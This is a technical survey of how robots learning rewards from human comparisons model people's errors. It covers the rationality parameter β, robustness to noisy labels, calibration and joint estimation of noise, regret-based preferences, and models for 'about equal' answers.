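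Fitting β gave better results with demonstrations (p = 0.02) and much better results when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because people answered almost perfectly. The study offers no evidence from real people that a fitted β beats the default for a robot that only asks for comparisons. It also doesn't show that the default is safe, because participants could read off the weights and step counts and nearly calculate the answer, which nobody can do when watching two arm motions.

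### How far a small modelling error can spread

In those experiments, the robot's model of the person was often badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that had the correct model of an irrational person with robots that always assumed a Boltzmann person with β = 10. In random decision problems and a driving task, the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a nearby reward because a bigger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann person concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one. Because β = 10 assumes little noise, the damage may come both from using the wrong kind of model and from assuming too little noise.

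Designers will never have a perfect model of the person, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of what the person does to the probability the model assumes.

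The discouraging result concerns a robot that learns from demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the robot's model in every situation and under every reward. The demonstrations are the ones this person is most likely to give, yet the robot's squared error in the reward is more than half the largest error possible. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by raising the probability of exactly the demonstrated actions, under certain rewards only, in intervals so narrow that the divergence from the robot's model barely changes. A real person is unlikely to deviate from the model at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a question with two answers has no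 narrow interval in which to raise the probability.

The encouraging result sets a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The condition requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards by at least an amount c everywhere as the reward parameters change. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Under this condition, halving the modelling error halves the limit on the reward error. A single Boltzmann comparison doesn't meet the condition when there are several weights, because its likelihood is flat in any direction in which the two trajectories don't differ. A set of questions that together vary every feature gives curvature in all directions, so a similar limit is plausible for comparisons, but Hong and colleagues did not prove one.

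The same divergence helps explain why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. For a gap of 1, the divergence is 1.23 if the person's β is 0.5 and the robot assumes 5, but only 0.44 if the two values are swapped. When the assumed β is too low, the divergence can never exceed 0.69, because at worst the robot treats the answer as a coin toss. There is no such limit when the assumed β is too high, because the robot may assign almost no probability to an answer the person gives a third of the time.

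Hong and colleagues also used simulations to test how the reward error depends on the modelling error. In three gridworlds and the game Lunar Lander, they gave simulated demonstrators wrong beliefs about the physics, shortened their planning horizon or stopped their training early, depending on the game. The reward error grew gradually with the modelling error. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, most of whom misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings. As they moved the robot's model from a near-optimal player towards this imitation, the reward error fell. This test is closer to real behaviour than the others, but the simulated person is still a program that averages ten players.

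### Teachers that give wrong labels

A neural network can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling its reward, but it can still fit wrong answers too closely. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark B-Pref, the networks give each time step a reward between −1 and 1. The total rewards of two 50-step clips can therefore differ by up to 100, which is enough for a network to predict the labelled answer for any pair with a probability close to 1, even when the label is wrong.

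When B-Pref appeared in 2021, most researchers tested their methods on a simulated teacher that never erred. Lee and colleagues added five others, each with one flaw or habit:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Picks by the Boltzmann model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then flips 10% of its answers |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if the gap is small |
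| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips score low |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The two learning algorithms that often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake were tested on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Mistake corrupts easy and hard comparisons alike, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain the resulting labels. No single β fits them either, because 90% accuracy corresponds to β = 22 at a gap of 0.1, 2.2 at a gap of 1 and 0.73 at a gap of 3. Any fixed β therefore makes the robot trust the teacher too much on easy questions or too little on hard ones.

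On Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, the Equal and Skip teachers unexpectedly produced better results than the Oracle. A likely reason is that the Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost the same. A Boltzmann model predicts that answers to such close calls will split about evenly, so a learner that uses one infers a real gap from the Oracle's consistent choices. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern with PEBBLE, one of the two algorithms in B-Pref. PEBBLE's average score on Quadruped was 620 with the Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, although the scores varied widely between runs. Another algorithm, MRN, did no better with Equal or Skip than with the Oracle, so the advantage depends on the learner.

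Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% with 95%, but it barely helped with Mistake. This result isn't evidence against a floor on the error rate, even though the two methods look similar. Under label smoothing, a wrong label on an easy pair still affects the learned reward almost as strongly as before, whereas a floor in the response model weakens that effect as the network becomes more confident that the label is wrong.

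Cheng and colleagues went further with RIME, which filters the labels by comparing each one with the network's own prediction. It leaves out labels that differ too much from the prediction, and reverses any label to which the network gives a probability below one in a thousand. With 30% of the labels wrong, RIME scored 741 on a two-legged walking task, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, and succeeded at pressing a button 80% of the time, compared with 22%. With half as many labels, RIME scored only 493 on the walking task and succeeded 39% of the time with the button.

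In a test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. After 100 answers, the robot trained with RIME could do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. Some of the disagreements may have reflected different opinions of what makes a good backflip rather than mistakes, so 40% is an upper estimate of the students' error rate.

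*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward networks at once. Each network selects the 60% of labels that best match its predictions and passes them to one of the others, so no network filters its own training labels. The robot also starts from one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of the labels flipped, it reached success rates of up to 90% on manipulation tasks. Other methods given the same demonstrations scored nearly 40 percentage points lower on the button task and 70 lower on a hammering task, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result.

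Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, don't use the Boltzmann model. They split up the pairs, put the winners in one set and the losers in another, and reward behaviour for its similarity to the winners as a group. A few wrong labels hardly change the set of winners as a whole. When they added further random errors to real people's answers, their method's results stayed stable up to an added error rate of 20%, while some competitors lost as much as 73% on individual datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. The drawback is that the method discards the information about which trajectory beat which, so a mediocre motion that won against a terrible one counts as a good example.

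All three methods were tested with errors that fall at random, as Mistake's do. Li and colleagues (2026) showed that where the errors fall can change the results greatly. On a running task, RIME scored 473 when they flipped 30% of the labels at random, but 182 when they flipped the 30% of pairs on which the learner's predicted rewards were closest. When they flipped the closest 40%, it learned almost nothing. On the two-legged walking task, RIME did better with 30% close-pair errors (498) than with 30% random errors (363). These close-pair errors are also harsher than Stoc's, because Li and colleagues flipped every label in the selected group, whereas a Boltzmann person is never wrong more than half the time, however close the two options are.

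A teacher's error rate alone is a poor guide to how well a robot will learn. In another test, Li and colleagues used an AI model that can interpret images as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. The smallest version got 46% of its labels wrong, yet the learner scored −201, where 0 is best. With the same share of random errors, it scored −2,237. Most of the model's wrong labels concerned images that looked alike, so they did little harm. With a larger version that got 7% of its labels wrong, the learner did worse than with random errors, scoring −158 against −22, though that comparison rests on a single run.

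These filters are of little use to a robot that estimates a few weights from 30 answers. Cheng and colleagues used between 500 and 80,000 labels for each simulated task, and a robot with 30 would lose too much information by discarding many. Also, if its β is too high, the answers it rates least likely may be honest. A floor on the error rate suits such a robot better, because it keeps every answer.

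## Estimating the noise level and checking the fit

A designer can measure β instead of guessing it, but counting a person's errors requires knowing the right answers, which depend on the weights the robot is trying to learn. In calibration, the designer tells the person which preferences to answer by, so the right answers are known. In joint inference, the robot estimates β and the weights together. The designer can also ask the same question twice and count contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

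### Calibration with a known reward

For calibration, the designer makes up a reward, explains it to the person and asks which of two trajectories is better by that reward. The designer can work out every reward gap, so β is the only unknown. The best estimate is the value that makes the answers most probable, which means maximising

ln L(β) = −Σ ln(1 + exp(−β dᵢ))

where dᵢ is the reward of the option the person chose in question i minus the reward of the other one. It is negative when the person chose the worse option.

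Suppose the person answers 20 questions, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 15 right. The likelihood is highest when the predicted share of right answers equals the observed share, so 1/(1 + exp(−β)) = 0.75, which gives β = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The standard error is 1/√(Σ gap² × p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. Here it is 1/√3.75, or about 0.5. A 95% interval for β runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, which corresponds to being right between about 52% and 89% of the time on these questions.

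If the person gets all 20 right, every increase in β makes the answers more probable, so the estimate is infinite. A robot that used this estimate would treat any later slip as impossible. The 20 answers rule out low values, since a person with β = 1.8 would get them all right only 5% of the time, but they set no upper limit. The designer therefore needs a prior on β. A convenient one has the same effect as adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer at a gap of 1. With this prior, the estimate for 20 out of 20 is ln 21 = 3.04, and the estimate for 15 out of 20 falls only from 1.10 to 0.98.

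The standard error also depends on the choice of pairs, and is smallest for those the person gets right about 92% of the time. Easier pairs produce hardly any errors to count, and on much harder pairs every plausible β predicts nearly even odds. Even with ideal pairs, 20 answers leave a standard error of a third of β, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 230 answers. Nobody knows β beforehand, so it makes sense to use pairs with a range of gaps.

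Ghosal and colleagues also used 20 answers, five for each of four randomly chosen rewards, and their fitted β lowered regret in most of their tests. They chose this procedure for its simplicity and did not present it as practical for everyday use. People can partly calculate their answers from stated weights, as in the user study, so calibration may overestimate β, which does more harm than underestimating it. The estimate also applies to the real task only if that task uses the same feature units and the same length of weight vector.

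### How β changed with the question

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, estimated β from people's own preferences about driving. After some comparisons, their robot also asked which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for the choice. In a pilot with a few users, they first estimated each user's weights, then asked about new driving situations and searched several thousand values of β for the most probable one. Any mistake in the estimated weights counts as noise in this procedure, so it tends to make the estimate of β too low.

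The average β was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. At a reward gap of 0.5, these values correspond to 69% and 94% correct answers. Users thought the feature questions helped them compare. But the two methods also chose different pairs. The method with feature questions favoured trajectories that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge, as Shubatt and Yang's work on trade-offs would predict. The pilot cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, a β measured with one kind of question may be wrong for another.

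In simulations based on the pilot, Basu and colleagues first gave the robot the correct noise levels. Over 20 sets of true weights, with 100 runs each, feature questions brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and lowered regret. Part of this advantage came from the simulated users' higher β for comparisons in that condition. But feature questions also helped when the simulated users made no errors, so the extra information was useful in itself.

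The next test gave the robot a wrong noise level for the feature answers only. The robot assumed β = 2.5 for these, below the pilot's estimate of 3.8, while the simulated users ranged from random to perfect. The results ranged from those of a robot that asked only for comparisons to those of a robot with perfect users, so even random feature answers did little harm. But the comparisons were free of errors and could outweigh bad feature answers, so the test doesn't show how much harm a wrong β for the comparisons would do.

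A more realistic response model does not always help the robot learn. When simulated users could skip feature questions they were unsure about, the robot gave the true weights a probability of 0.016 after 40 questions, compared with 0.012 when users could not skip. When Basu and colleagues added skipping to the robot's model of the user, the model became more accurate, but the probability fell to 0.003. They suspect that the rule for choosing questions worked badly with the new model. This simulation covered only one set of true weights. In the final study, ten real drivers, who could also skip, preferred the trajectory learned with feature questions 74% of the time.

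### Learning β and the weights together

Joint inference treats β as one more unknown with its own prior:

P(w, β | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(β) × Π P(answerᵢ | w, β)

A robot that represents its belief by samples includes a value of β in each sample, along with the weights. It averages over β by ignoring these values when it computes its belief about the weights.

Suppose the robot knows that one of A and B is better by 1 and that β is either 0.5 or 5, and considers all four combinations of β and the better option equally likely. If the person answers "A" four times, the probability that β = 5 rises to 85% and the probability that A is better rises to 98%. If the fourth answer is "B" instead, these probabilities are 5% and 74%. A robot that always assumed β = 5 would still be over 99.99% sure that A is better after the same three "A" answers and one "B".

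This works because the size of the gap is known. If the scale of the reward isn't fixed, the answers depend only on β times the gap, so an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences can estimate only the product βw. If the regression returns (3, 4) for speed and distance in the cup example, and the designer fixes the length of w at 1, then β is the length of the estimate, 5, and w is its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which are the balanced person's weights. The length must be fixed at exactly 1, because under the common rule that it is at most 1, w = (0.3, 0.4) with β = 10 would fit equally well, and the choice between them would depend only on the priors.

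*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does the same division with a separate estimate of β for each person. An error in one person's β rescales all of that person's reward gaps by the same factor, which leaves their ranking of trajectories unchanged. The error therefore matters mainly when a system adds up several people's rewards.

With few answers, joint inference fails in the same way as calibration with 20 right out of 20. If some weight vector agrees with every answer, the likelihood favours an infinite β, and such a vector is more likely to exist when there are many features. With seven features, as in Basu and colleagues' driving task, the chance that some weight vector agrees with every answer of a person who tosses a coin is 50% for 14 answers and 8% for 20. A robot without a prior on β could therefore mistake a person who answers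 at random for one who never errs.

Joint inference is easier with many people who want the same thing. *Relatively Rational* (2024) shows that the ratios between their β values can then be estimated from their answers, without calibration. If one person picks A over B 90% of the time and another 75%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the first person's β is twice the second's, whatever the difference in reward between A and B. Assuming that everyone wants the same thing is risky for a household robot, because a person with unusual tastes would look unreliable.

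*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits a β for each worker together with the rewards, rescaling the rewards to a fixed spread after each round. On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older, this raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%. The dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which left little to correct. On a smaller set of judgments about reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers who answered at random, always picked the same side or reversed their answers. As the share of artificial workers rose to 44%, the plain Boltzmann model lost a lot of accuracy, while methods with a β per worker lost the least. In simulations with few answers per worker, the estimates of each worker's β were less reliable.

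Two related methods use priors to stabilize such estimates. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a Bayesian model with a quality parameter for each rater, and *E³mo-Bench* (2026) puts a prior on each annotator's reliability, with separate values for different emotional dimensions. Knowledge about the shape of the reward can also help. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Liu, 2026) fits a utility function and the scale of Gumbel errors together, using what is already known about the person's attitude to risk. For demonstrations, researchers still normally fix β by hand, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With little data, that method worked best when it assumed a noisier demonstrator than the real one.

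### A different β for each question

Some recent methods vary β from answer to answer without fitting it to a person's choices. Merker and colleagues assume that β is zero for every feature except the one the robot has asked about. What the robot learned from their 12 participants clearly improved when the question named the feature. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features. For such people, β is not exactly zero for the other features. A designer could test this by fitting a small positive value and checking whether it predicts new answers better than zero does.

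In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the chosen answer, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The designer tunes the threshold θ and the steepness k on validation data. When trained this way on simulated labels, with three biased labels for every sound one, the language model answered 67.6% of a cognitive-bias test correctly, compared with about 1.7% with a fixed β. The formula isn't a complete response model, because β depends on which answer the person gave, so the probabilities of the two possible answers need not add up to 1. A robot could therefore use the formula to weigh answers it has received, but not to predict answers when choosing a question.

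Lee and Ok (2024) avoid estimating β in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*. Their update sets β to infinity and adds a flat error rate, which amounts to the constant-error model. They prove that with a finite β and no flat error rate, the estimate isn't guaranteed to approach the true weights, even with unlimited random questions. It would approach them if β were correct and the questions varied enough, so the theorem mainly shows the risk of using a wrong β. Like the constant-error model, their method has the drawback of ignoring the size of the gap.

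### Asking the same question twice

If a person picks the better option with probability p, and answers independently each time, two answers to the same question disagree with probability

d = 2p(1 − p), so that p = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Suppose a person answers 20 questions twice and contradicts themselves on six. Then d = 0.3, p is about 0.82 and β × gap is about 1.5. The designer still needs the learned weights to separate β from the gap. The estimate is also very rough, because with only 20 repeats d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, which would put β × gap anywhere from 2.9 down to 0.

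Repeats fail when people remember their first answer. They then look more reliable than they are, so the designer should put many other questions in between. Swapping the two trajectories between left and right on the repeat makes the question harder to recognise and exposes order effects:

| Person | Contradictions, same sides | Contradictions, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Right 75% of the time | 37.5% | 37.5% |
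| Answers at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left | 0% | 100% |
| Remembers every answer | 0% | 0% |

Boltzmann noise alone can't push the expected rate of changed answers above 50%, so a clearly higher rate after the options swap sides suggests that the person favours one side. To account for a milder bias, the designer can add a constant b to the model, P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap − b)), where the gap is the left option's reward minus the right's. At b = 0.5, a person who finds both options equal picks the left one 62% of the time. Randomising the sides keeps this bias from favouring any particular feature, but the bias still adds noise.

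Repeated questions can also show whether a low fitted β comes from noise in the person's answers or from errors in the model. Suppose someone contradicts themselves on only 5% of repeats, and this consistency doesn't come from remembering earlier answers or always picking the same side. A perfect model of that person would predict between 95% and 97% of their answers. If the robot predicts only 75%, most of its errors come from its own model, perhaps because a feature is missing. Joint inference would account for those errors by lowering β, which would make a consistent person look noisy.

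### Testing predictions on new answers

To compare response models, the designer fits each one to part of the answers and averages −ln P(answer) over the rest. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.693. Unlike a count of correct predictions, this loss penalises overconfidence. If a model assigns 95% probability to its predicted answer every time and is right 80% of the time, its loss is 0.64, hardly better than a coin toss. If it assigned 80% to the same predictions, its loss would be 0.50. The held-out questions should be random, because a robot that chooses its own questions picks pairs that are unusual under its current belief.

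The same held-out answers can be used to plot error rate against reward gap, and the shape of the curve distinguishes constant, gradual and mixed errors. With real people, an "error" is an answer that disagrees with the robot's prediction. Mistakes in the learned weights can make the robot predict the wrong winner for a pair, which flattens the curve and can look like a high floor on the error rate. If the true error rate is 20%, the rate measured from a group of 20 answers has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so one person's answers can be split into three or four wide groups at most.

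In their delivery game, Knox and colleagues used held-out loss to compare summed reward with regret, their term for how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. For each model, they fitted a reward scale, which plays the same role as β, on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. Without the fitted scale, a model could have lost only because its scale was wrong. Regret's loss was lower by 0.047 per answer, which is overwhelming evidence in its favour over the full set of answers. Over 30 answers from one person, the same difference would give odds of only about 4 to 1, so the choice between such models should be based on pooled data.

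### When people judge by regret

A clip's regret is distinct from the regret used to score a robot. When actions have predictable outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given state onwards. Under the Boltzmann formula, the person is more likely to choose the clip with the lower regret.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point with every step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) = −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends at V = −3. In another it takes two steps away and ends at V = −7. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first.

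A designer can look for this by taking pairs with the same difference in summed reward and checking whether people favour the clip that ends in a better position. Knox and colleagues did so for the two reward differences with enough answers, and found a clear correlation in both (at least 0.3). When they split the human answers into small sets of roughly 18 to 90, the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With larger sets both models did well, though the regret model usually did slightly better.

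They also proved that when people judge outcomes by summed reward, even unlimited answers can fail to determine the best behaviour. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. A person who judges by summed reward and never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers can't show which action is better. With Boltzmann noise, the frequency of errors would reveal how far apart the outcomes are. A person who judges by regret considers whether the gamble was a good decision, so their answers differ between the two cases even without noise.

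The regret model has two drawbacks. The robot must work out the best possible behaviour for every reward it considers, which Knox and colleagues could only approximate, and it must assume that people recognise good decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler, and explores influencing people to answer in the way the robot's model assumes, instead of changing the model. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a robot that reads regret-based answers as summed reward learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage is how far each action falls short of the best one.

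### Fatigue and drift

A model that assumes one β and one w for the whole session fits worse if the person gets tired, which lowers β, or if their preferences drift, which changes the weights w. To tell these apart, the designer can repeat some questions within the first half of the session, some within the second half and some across the two. More contradictions within the second half than within the first suggest fatigue. If each half is consistent in itself but the two disagree, the person's preferences have probably changed.

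To check for fatigue, the designer should compare early and late answers at similar gaps, because a robot that learns as it goes may ask closer questions later, which would raise the error rate even if the person isn't tired. One person rarely gives enough answers for this comparison. With 20 questions in each half and the numbers from the calibration example, the estimate of β could easily fall from 1.1 to 0.55 by chance, so finding out how long a session can be takes several participants. A tired person needs a break or a shorter session, whereas after a change of mind the robot should give less weight to the older answers.

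## Offering an "about equal" answer

A strict query makes the person pick one of two trajectories, even if they have no preference. A weak query adds a third answer, usually "about equal". This spares people an arbitrary choice, but the robot needs a model of when people give that answer, and the right model depends on what they mean by it.

People who answer "about equal" can mean different things. With the cup-carrying arm, one person finds the fast trajectory A and the wide trajectory B equally good because the extra speed is worth as much to them as the extra distance from the laptop. Another person can't see a difference, say between an arm that passes the laptop at 40 centimetres and one that passes it at 41. A third sees the differences clearly but can't weigh speed against distance. Others dislike both trajectories, perhaps because both spill coffee, and have no other way to say so.

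Under the usual model, the robot infers from an "about equal" answer that the reward gap is small. This is correct for people who find the options equally good, and mostly correct for people who can't see a difference. It may be badly wrong for people who can't compare the options, since Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that people struggle with strong trade-offs even when the values aren't close. Disliking both options isn't evidence of a small gap either, because one spill may be much worse than the other. The model also can't represent that dislike, because it depends only on the gap.

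One solution is to offer more than one extra button. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. They trained the reward on the equal pairs and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. (B-Pref's Skip teacher simulates a button for bad pairs.)

The wording of the extra button also matters. In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) start from the idea that a person's uncertainty carries information about what they want. They tried two labels, "About Equal" and "I am not sure", and expected the label to affect how people performed. A person might choose "I am not sure" either because the options seem equal or because they can't weigh them. "About equal" is therefore the safer label if the robot will take the answer to mean that the gap between the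 options is small.

### The threshold model

In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues extend the Boltzmann model with an indifference threshold, δ ≥ 0. Write g for β times the reward gap, R(A) − R(B). They leave β at 1, so in their experiments g is simply the gap. The three answers have these probabilities:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P(equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

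The formulas follow from the same random errors as the Boltzmann model. The person perceives g plus an error. They pick A if the sum is above δ, pick B if it is below −δ, and answer "about equal" if it lies in between. The error is the difference between two Gumbel errors, which has a logistic distribution, so P(A), the chance that the sum is above δ, is the logistic function of g − δ. The probability of "about equal" is 1 − P(A) − P(B), which simplifies to the product above.

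Statisticians know this as the Rao-Kupper model, after a paper of 1967. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges' senses aren't sharp enough to detect small differences, so a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. They wrote the model with a factor θ:

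P(A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + θ exp(βR(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βR(A)) gives the first formula again, with θ = exp(δ). The factor θ increases the other option's strength, so each option has to beat the other by a margin. At δ = 0 the factor is 1, ties have probability zero, and the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model.

With δ = 1 and β = 1, the model predicts the following answers when A is the better option:

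| Reward gap | "A" | "B" | "About equal" | Wrong answers to a strict query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% | none possible |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

δ is not a sharp cut-off. People sometimes state a preference when the gap is zero, because noise pushes the perceived gap past the threshold, and they sometimes answer "about equal" when the gap is 3. A more useful reading is that δ is the value of g at which the person names the better option half the time. In units of reward, that happens at a gap of δ/β. For a person with β = 5 and δ = 1, it is 0.2, slightly more than the balanced person's gap between A and B.

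The table also shows that the extra button can make the other answers more reliable. At a gap of 2, 12% of answers to a strict query are wrong, compared with 5% for a weak query. Among people who state a preference in the weak query, 94% are right, compared with 88% in the strict query. The button removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones because a wrong answer now requires an error large enough to push the perceived gap past −δ, not just past zero.

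### How an "equal" answer moves the belief

Suppose the robot again starts out thinking the hasty, the balanced and the careful person equally likely, and assumes β = 5 and δ = 1. It asks about A and B, and the person answers "about equal". The hasty person would give this answer 29% of the time, the balanced person 39% and the careful person 20%. Bayes' rule moves the belief from one third each to 33% hasty, 45% balanced and 22% careful. Belief in the balanced person rises because their gap, 0.18, is the smallest of the three.

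A strict answer puts the person's weights on one side of a line, while a tie puts them near it. For A and B, the gap is exactly zero when 0.5 times the weight on speed equals 0.6 times the weight on distance. Among weights of length 1 with both values positive, only (0.77, 0.64) fits. The answer "about equal" is an estimate of the person's exchange rate between speed and distance. It misleads the robot when it comes from someone who can't compare the two, because that person has no settled exchange rate. With more than two features, one tie leaves many combinations of weights open, so the robot needs ties or choices on other pairs to narrow them down.

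In this example, the expected information gain is 0.31 bits for the strict query and 0.36 bits for the weak one, so offering the third answer raises it by about a sixth. A small difference in reward between the options can also come from small weights. If the robot allows the weight vector to be shorter than 1, every "about equal" answer shifts some probability towards the person caring little about any of the features.

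### Davidson's model, hard thresholds and the half-and-half label

The Rao-Kupper model breaks Luce's axiom, because offering the third answer changes the odds of A against B. In the table, the odds at a gap of 2 rise from 7 to 1 in the strict query to 15 to 1 in the weak query. In 1970 Davidson proposed a model that keeps the odds at exp(g) and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two choices. In terms of g, it reads

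P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g) + 2ν exp(−g/2))

P(equal) = 2ν exp(−g/2) × P(A)

where ν ≥ 0 sets how common ties are. With ν = 0.86, equal options produce ties 46% of the time, as in the Rao-Kupper model with δ = 1. At a gap of 2, however, Davidson's model predicts 57% "A", 8% "B" and 36% "about equal", with far more ties than Rao and Kupper's 22%. Its ties take the same proportion from right and wrong answers, so people who state a preference are right 88% of the time, no more often than in a strict query. To find out which model fits better, a designer can ask some questions in both forms and check whether stated preferences become more reliable when people can call a tie.

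The two models have performed similarly in practice. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018), in *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank*, used them to rank web pages in a Yahoo! dataset of 473,134 documents, in which two documents tie if human judges gave them the same relevance grade. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, Davidson's model scored 0.494 and Rao and Kupper's 0.495 with the basic features, and 0.501 and 0.503 with an expanded set. A plain Boltzmann-type model that ignored tied pairs scored 0.492 and 0.505, so modelling ties made little difference there. (The parameter in Tran and colleagues' version of Davidson's formula is twice ν, which matters to anyone copying a value from one paper to another.)

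A simpler model is a hard threshold, where the person answers "about equal" when, and only when, the gap is below some value ε, as B-Pref's Equal teacher does. After a single tie, a robot with this model would rule out every reward that gives a larger gap, including the true one if the person pressed the button by mistake. Holladay and colleagues start from such a threshold but soften it in their algorithm, CLAUS, by making the likelihood of a tie proportional to exp(−gap²/ε²). This is still strict, since at a gap of 2ε the term is about 1/55 of its value at a gap of zero.

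Methods that learn the reward with a neural network often have no separate model of ties. They keep the Boltzmann formula and give a tied pair the label (0.5, 0.5), as Christiano and colleagues did. The training loss for such a pair is

−½ ln P(A) − ½ ln P(B)

which is smallest when the two options have equal rewards. In effect, the network counts a tie as half a vote for each option. This is the limit of Davidson's model as ν approaches zero, where ties become very rare. The label works for training, but it gives the robot no probability of a tie, because P(A) and P(B) already add up to 1. A robot that relies on it can learn from ties but can't allow for them when it chooses its next question.

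These models differ most in how strongly a tie counts against a large gap. The next table compares a gap of zero with larger gaps and gives the factor by which a tie is more likely at zero:

| Treatment of ties | Against a gap of 2 | Against a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, δ = 1 | 2.1 | 30 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.86 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Label (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Hard threshold at 1 | infinite | infinite |

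The threshold model extracts more information from each tie if people press "about equal" only for close calls. But if they sometimes press it because they can't compare the options, the threshold model will cause larger errors than Davidson's model or the half-and-half label.

### Simulated people with a third button

Bıyık and colleagues tested weak queries on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm that reaches among obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 people with δ = 1. Compared with strict queries, weak queries brought the learned weights closer to the true ones faster, and the simulated people consistently gave fewer wrong answers.

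The improvement could come from fewer wrong answers or from the information in the ties themselves. To separate these effects, the researchers ran the weak queries again with two robots. One learned from the ties, while the other ignored them and only removed those questions from its list to avoid repeating them. Both robots avoided the same kind of wrong answer, so the difference between them measures the value of the information in the ties. Learning from the ties helped with the car, the tossing robot and the Fetch arm, but made very little difference in the linear system.

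In these tests, the robot knew that δ was 1. In another test, each simulated person had their own δ, drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the robot assumed only that δ wasn't negative. Not knowing δ slowed learning, but weak queries still beat strict ones.

The simulated people all followed the robot's own model, so none of them pressed "about equal" for other reasons, such as being unable to compare two motions, disliking both or wanting to finish the session. The results show that offering "about equal" helps if people use it as the model predicts, even when their exact threshold is unknown. The simulations did not test whether real people use it that way.

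### Real people and the third button

In their experiments with real participants, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the Fetch robot, Bıyık and colleagues used only strict queries, but after each one they asked whether the person could tell the difference between the options. With an older method of choosing questions, participants sometimes said they couldn't, although they had just had to pick one. This shows that an "about equal" answer would sometimes be useful to real people, but it doesn't show how they would use it.

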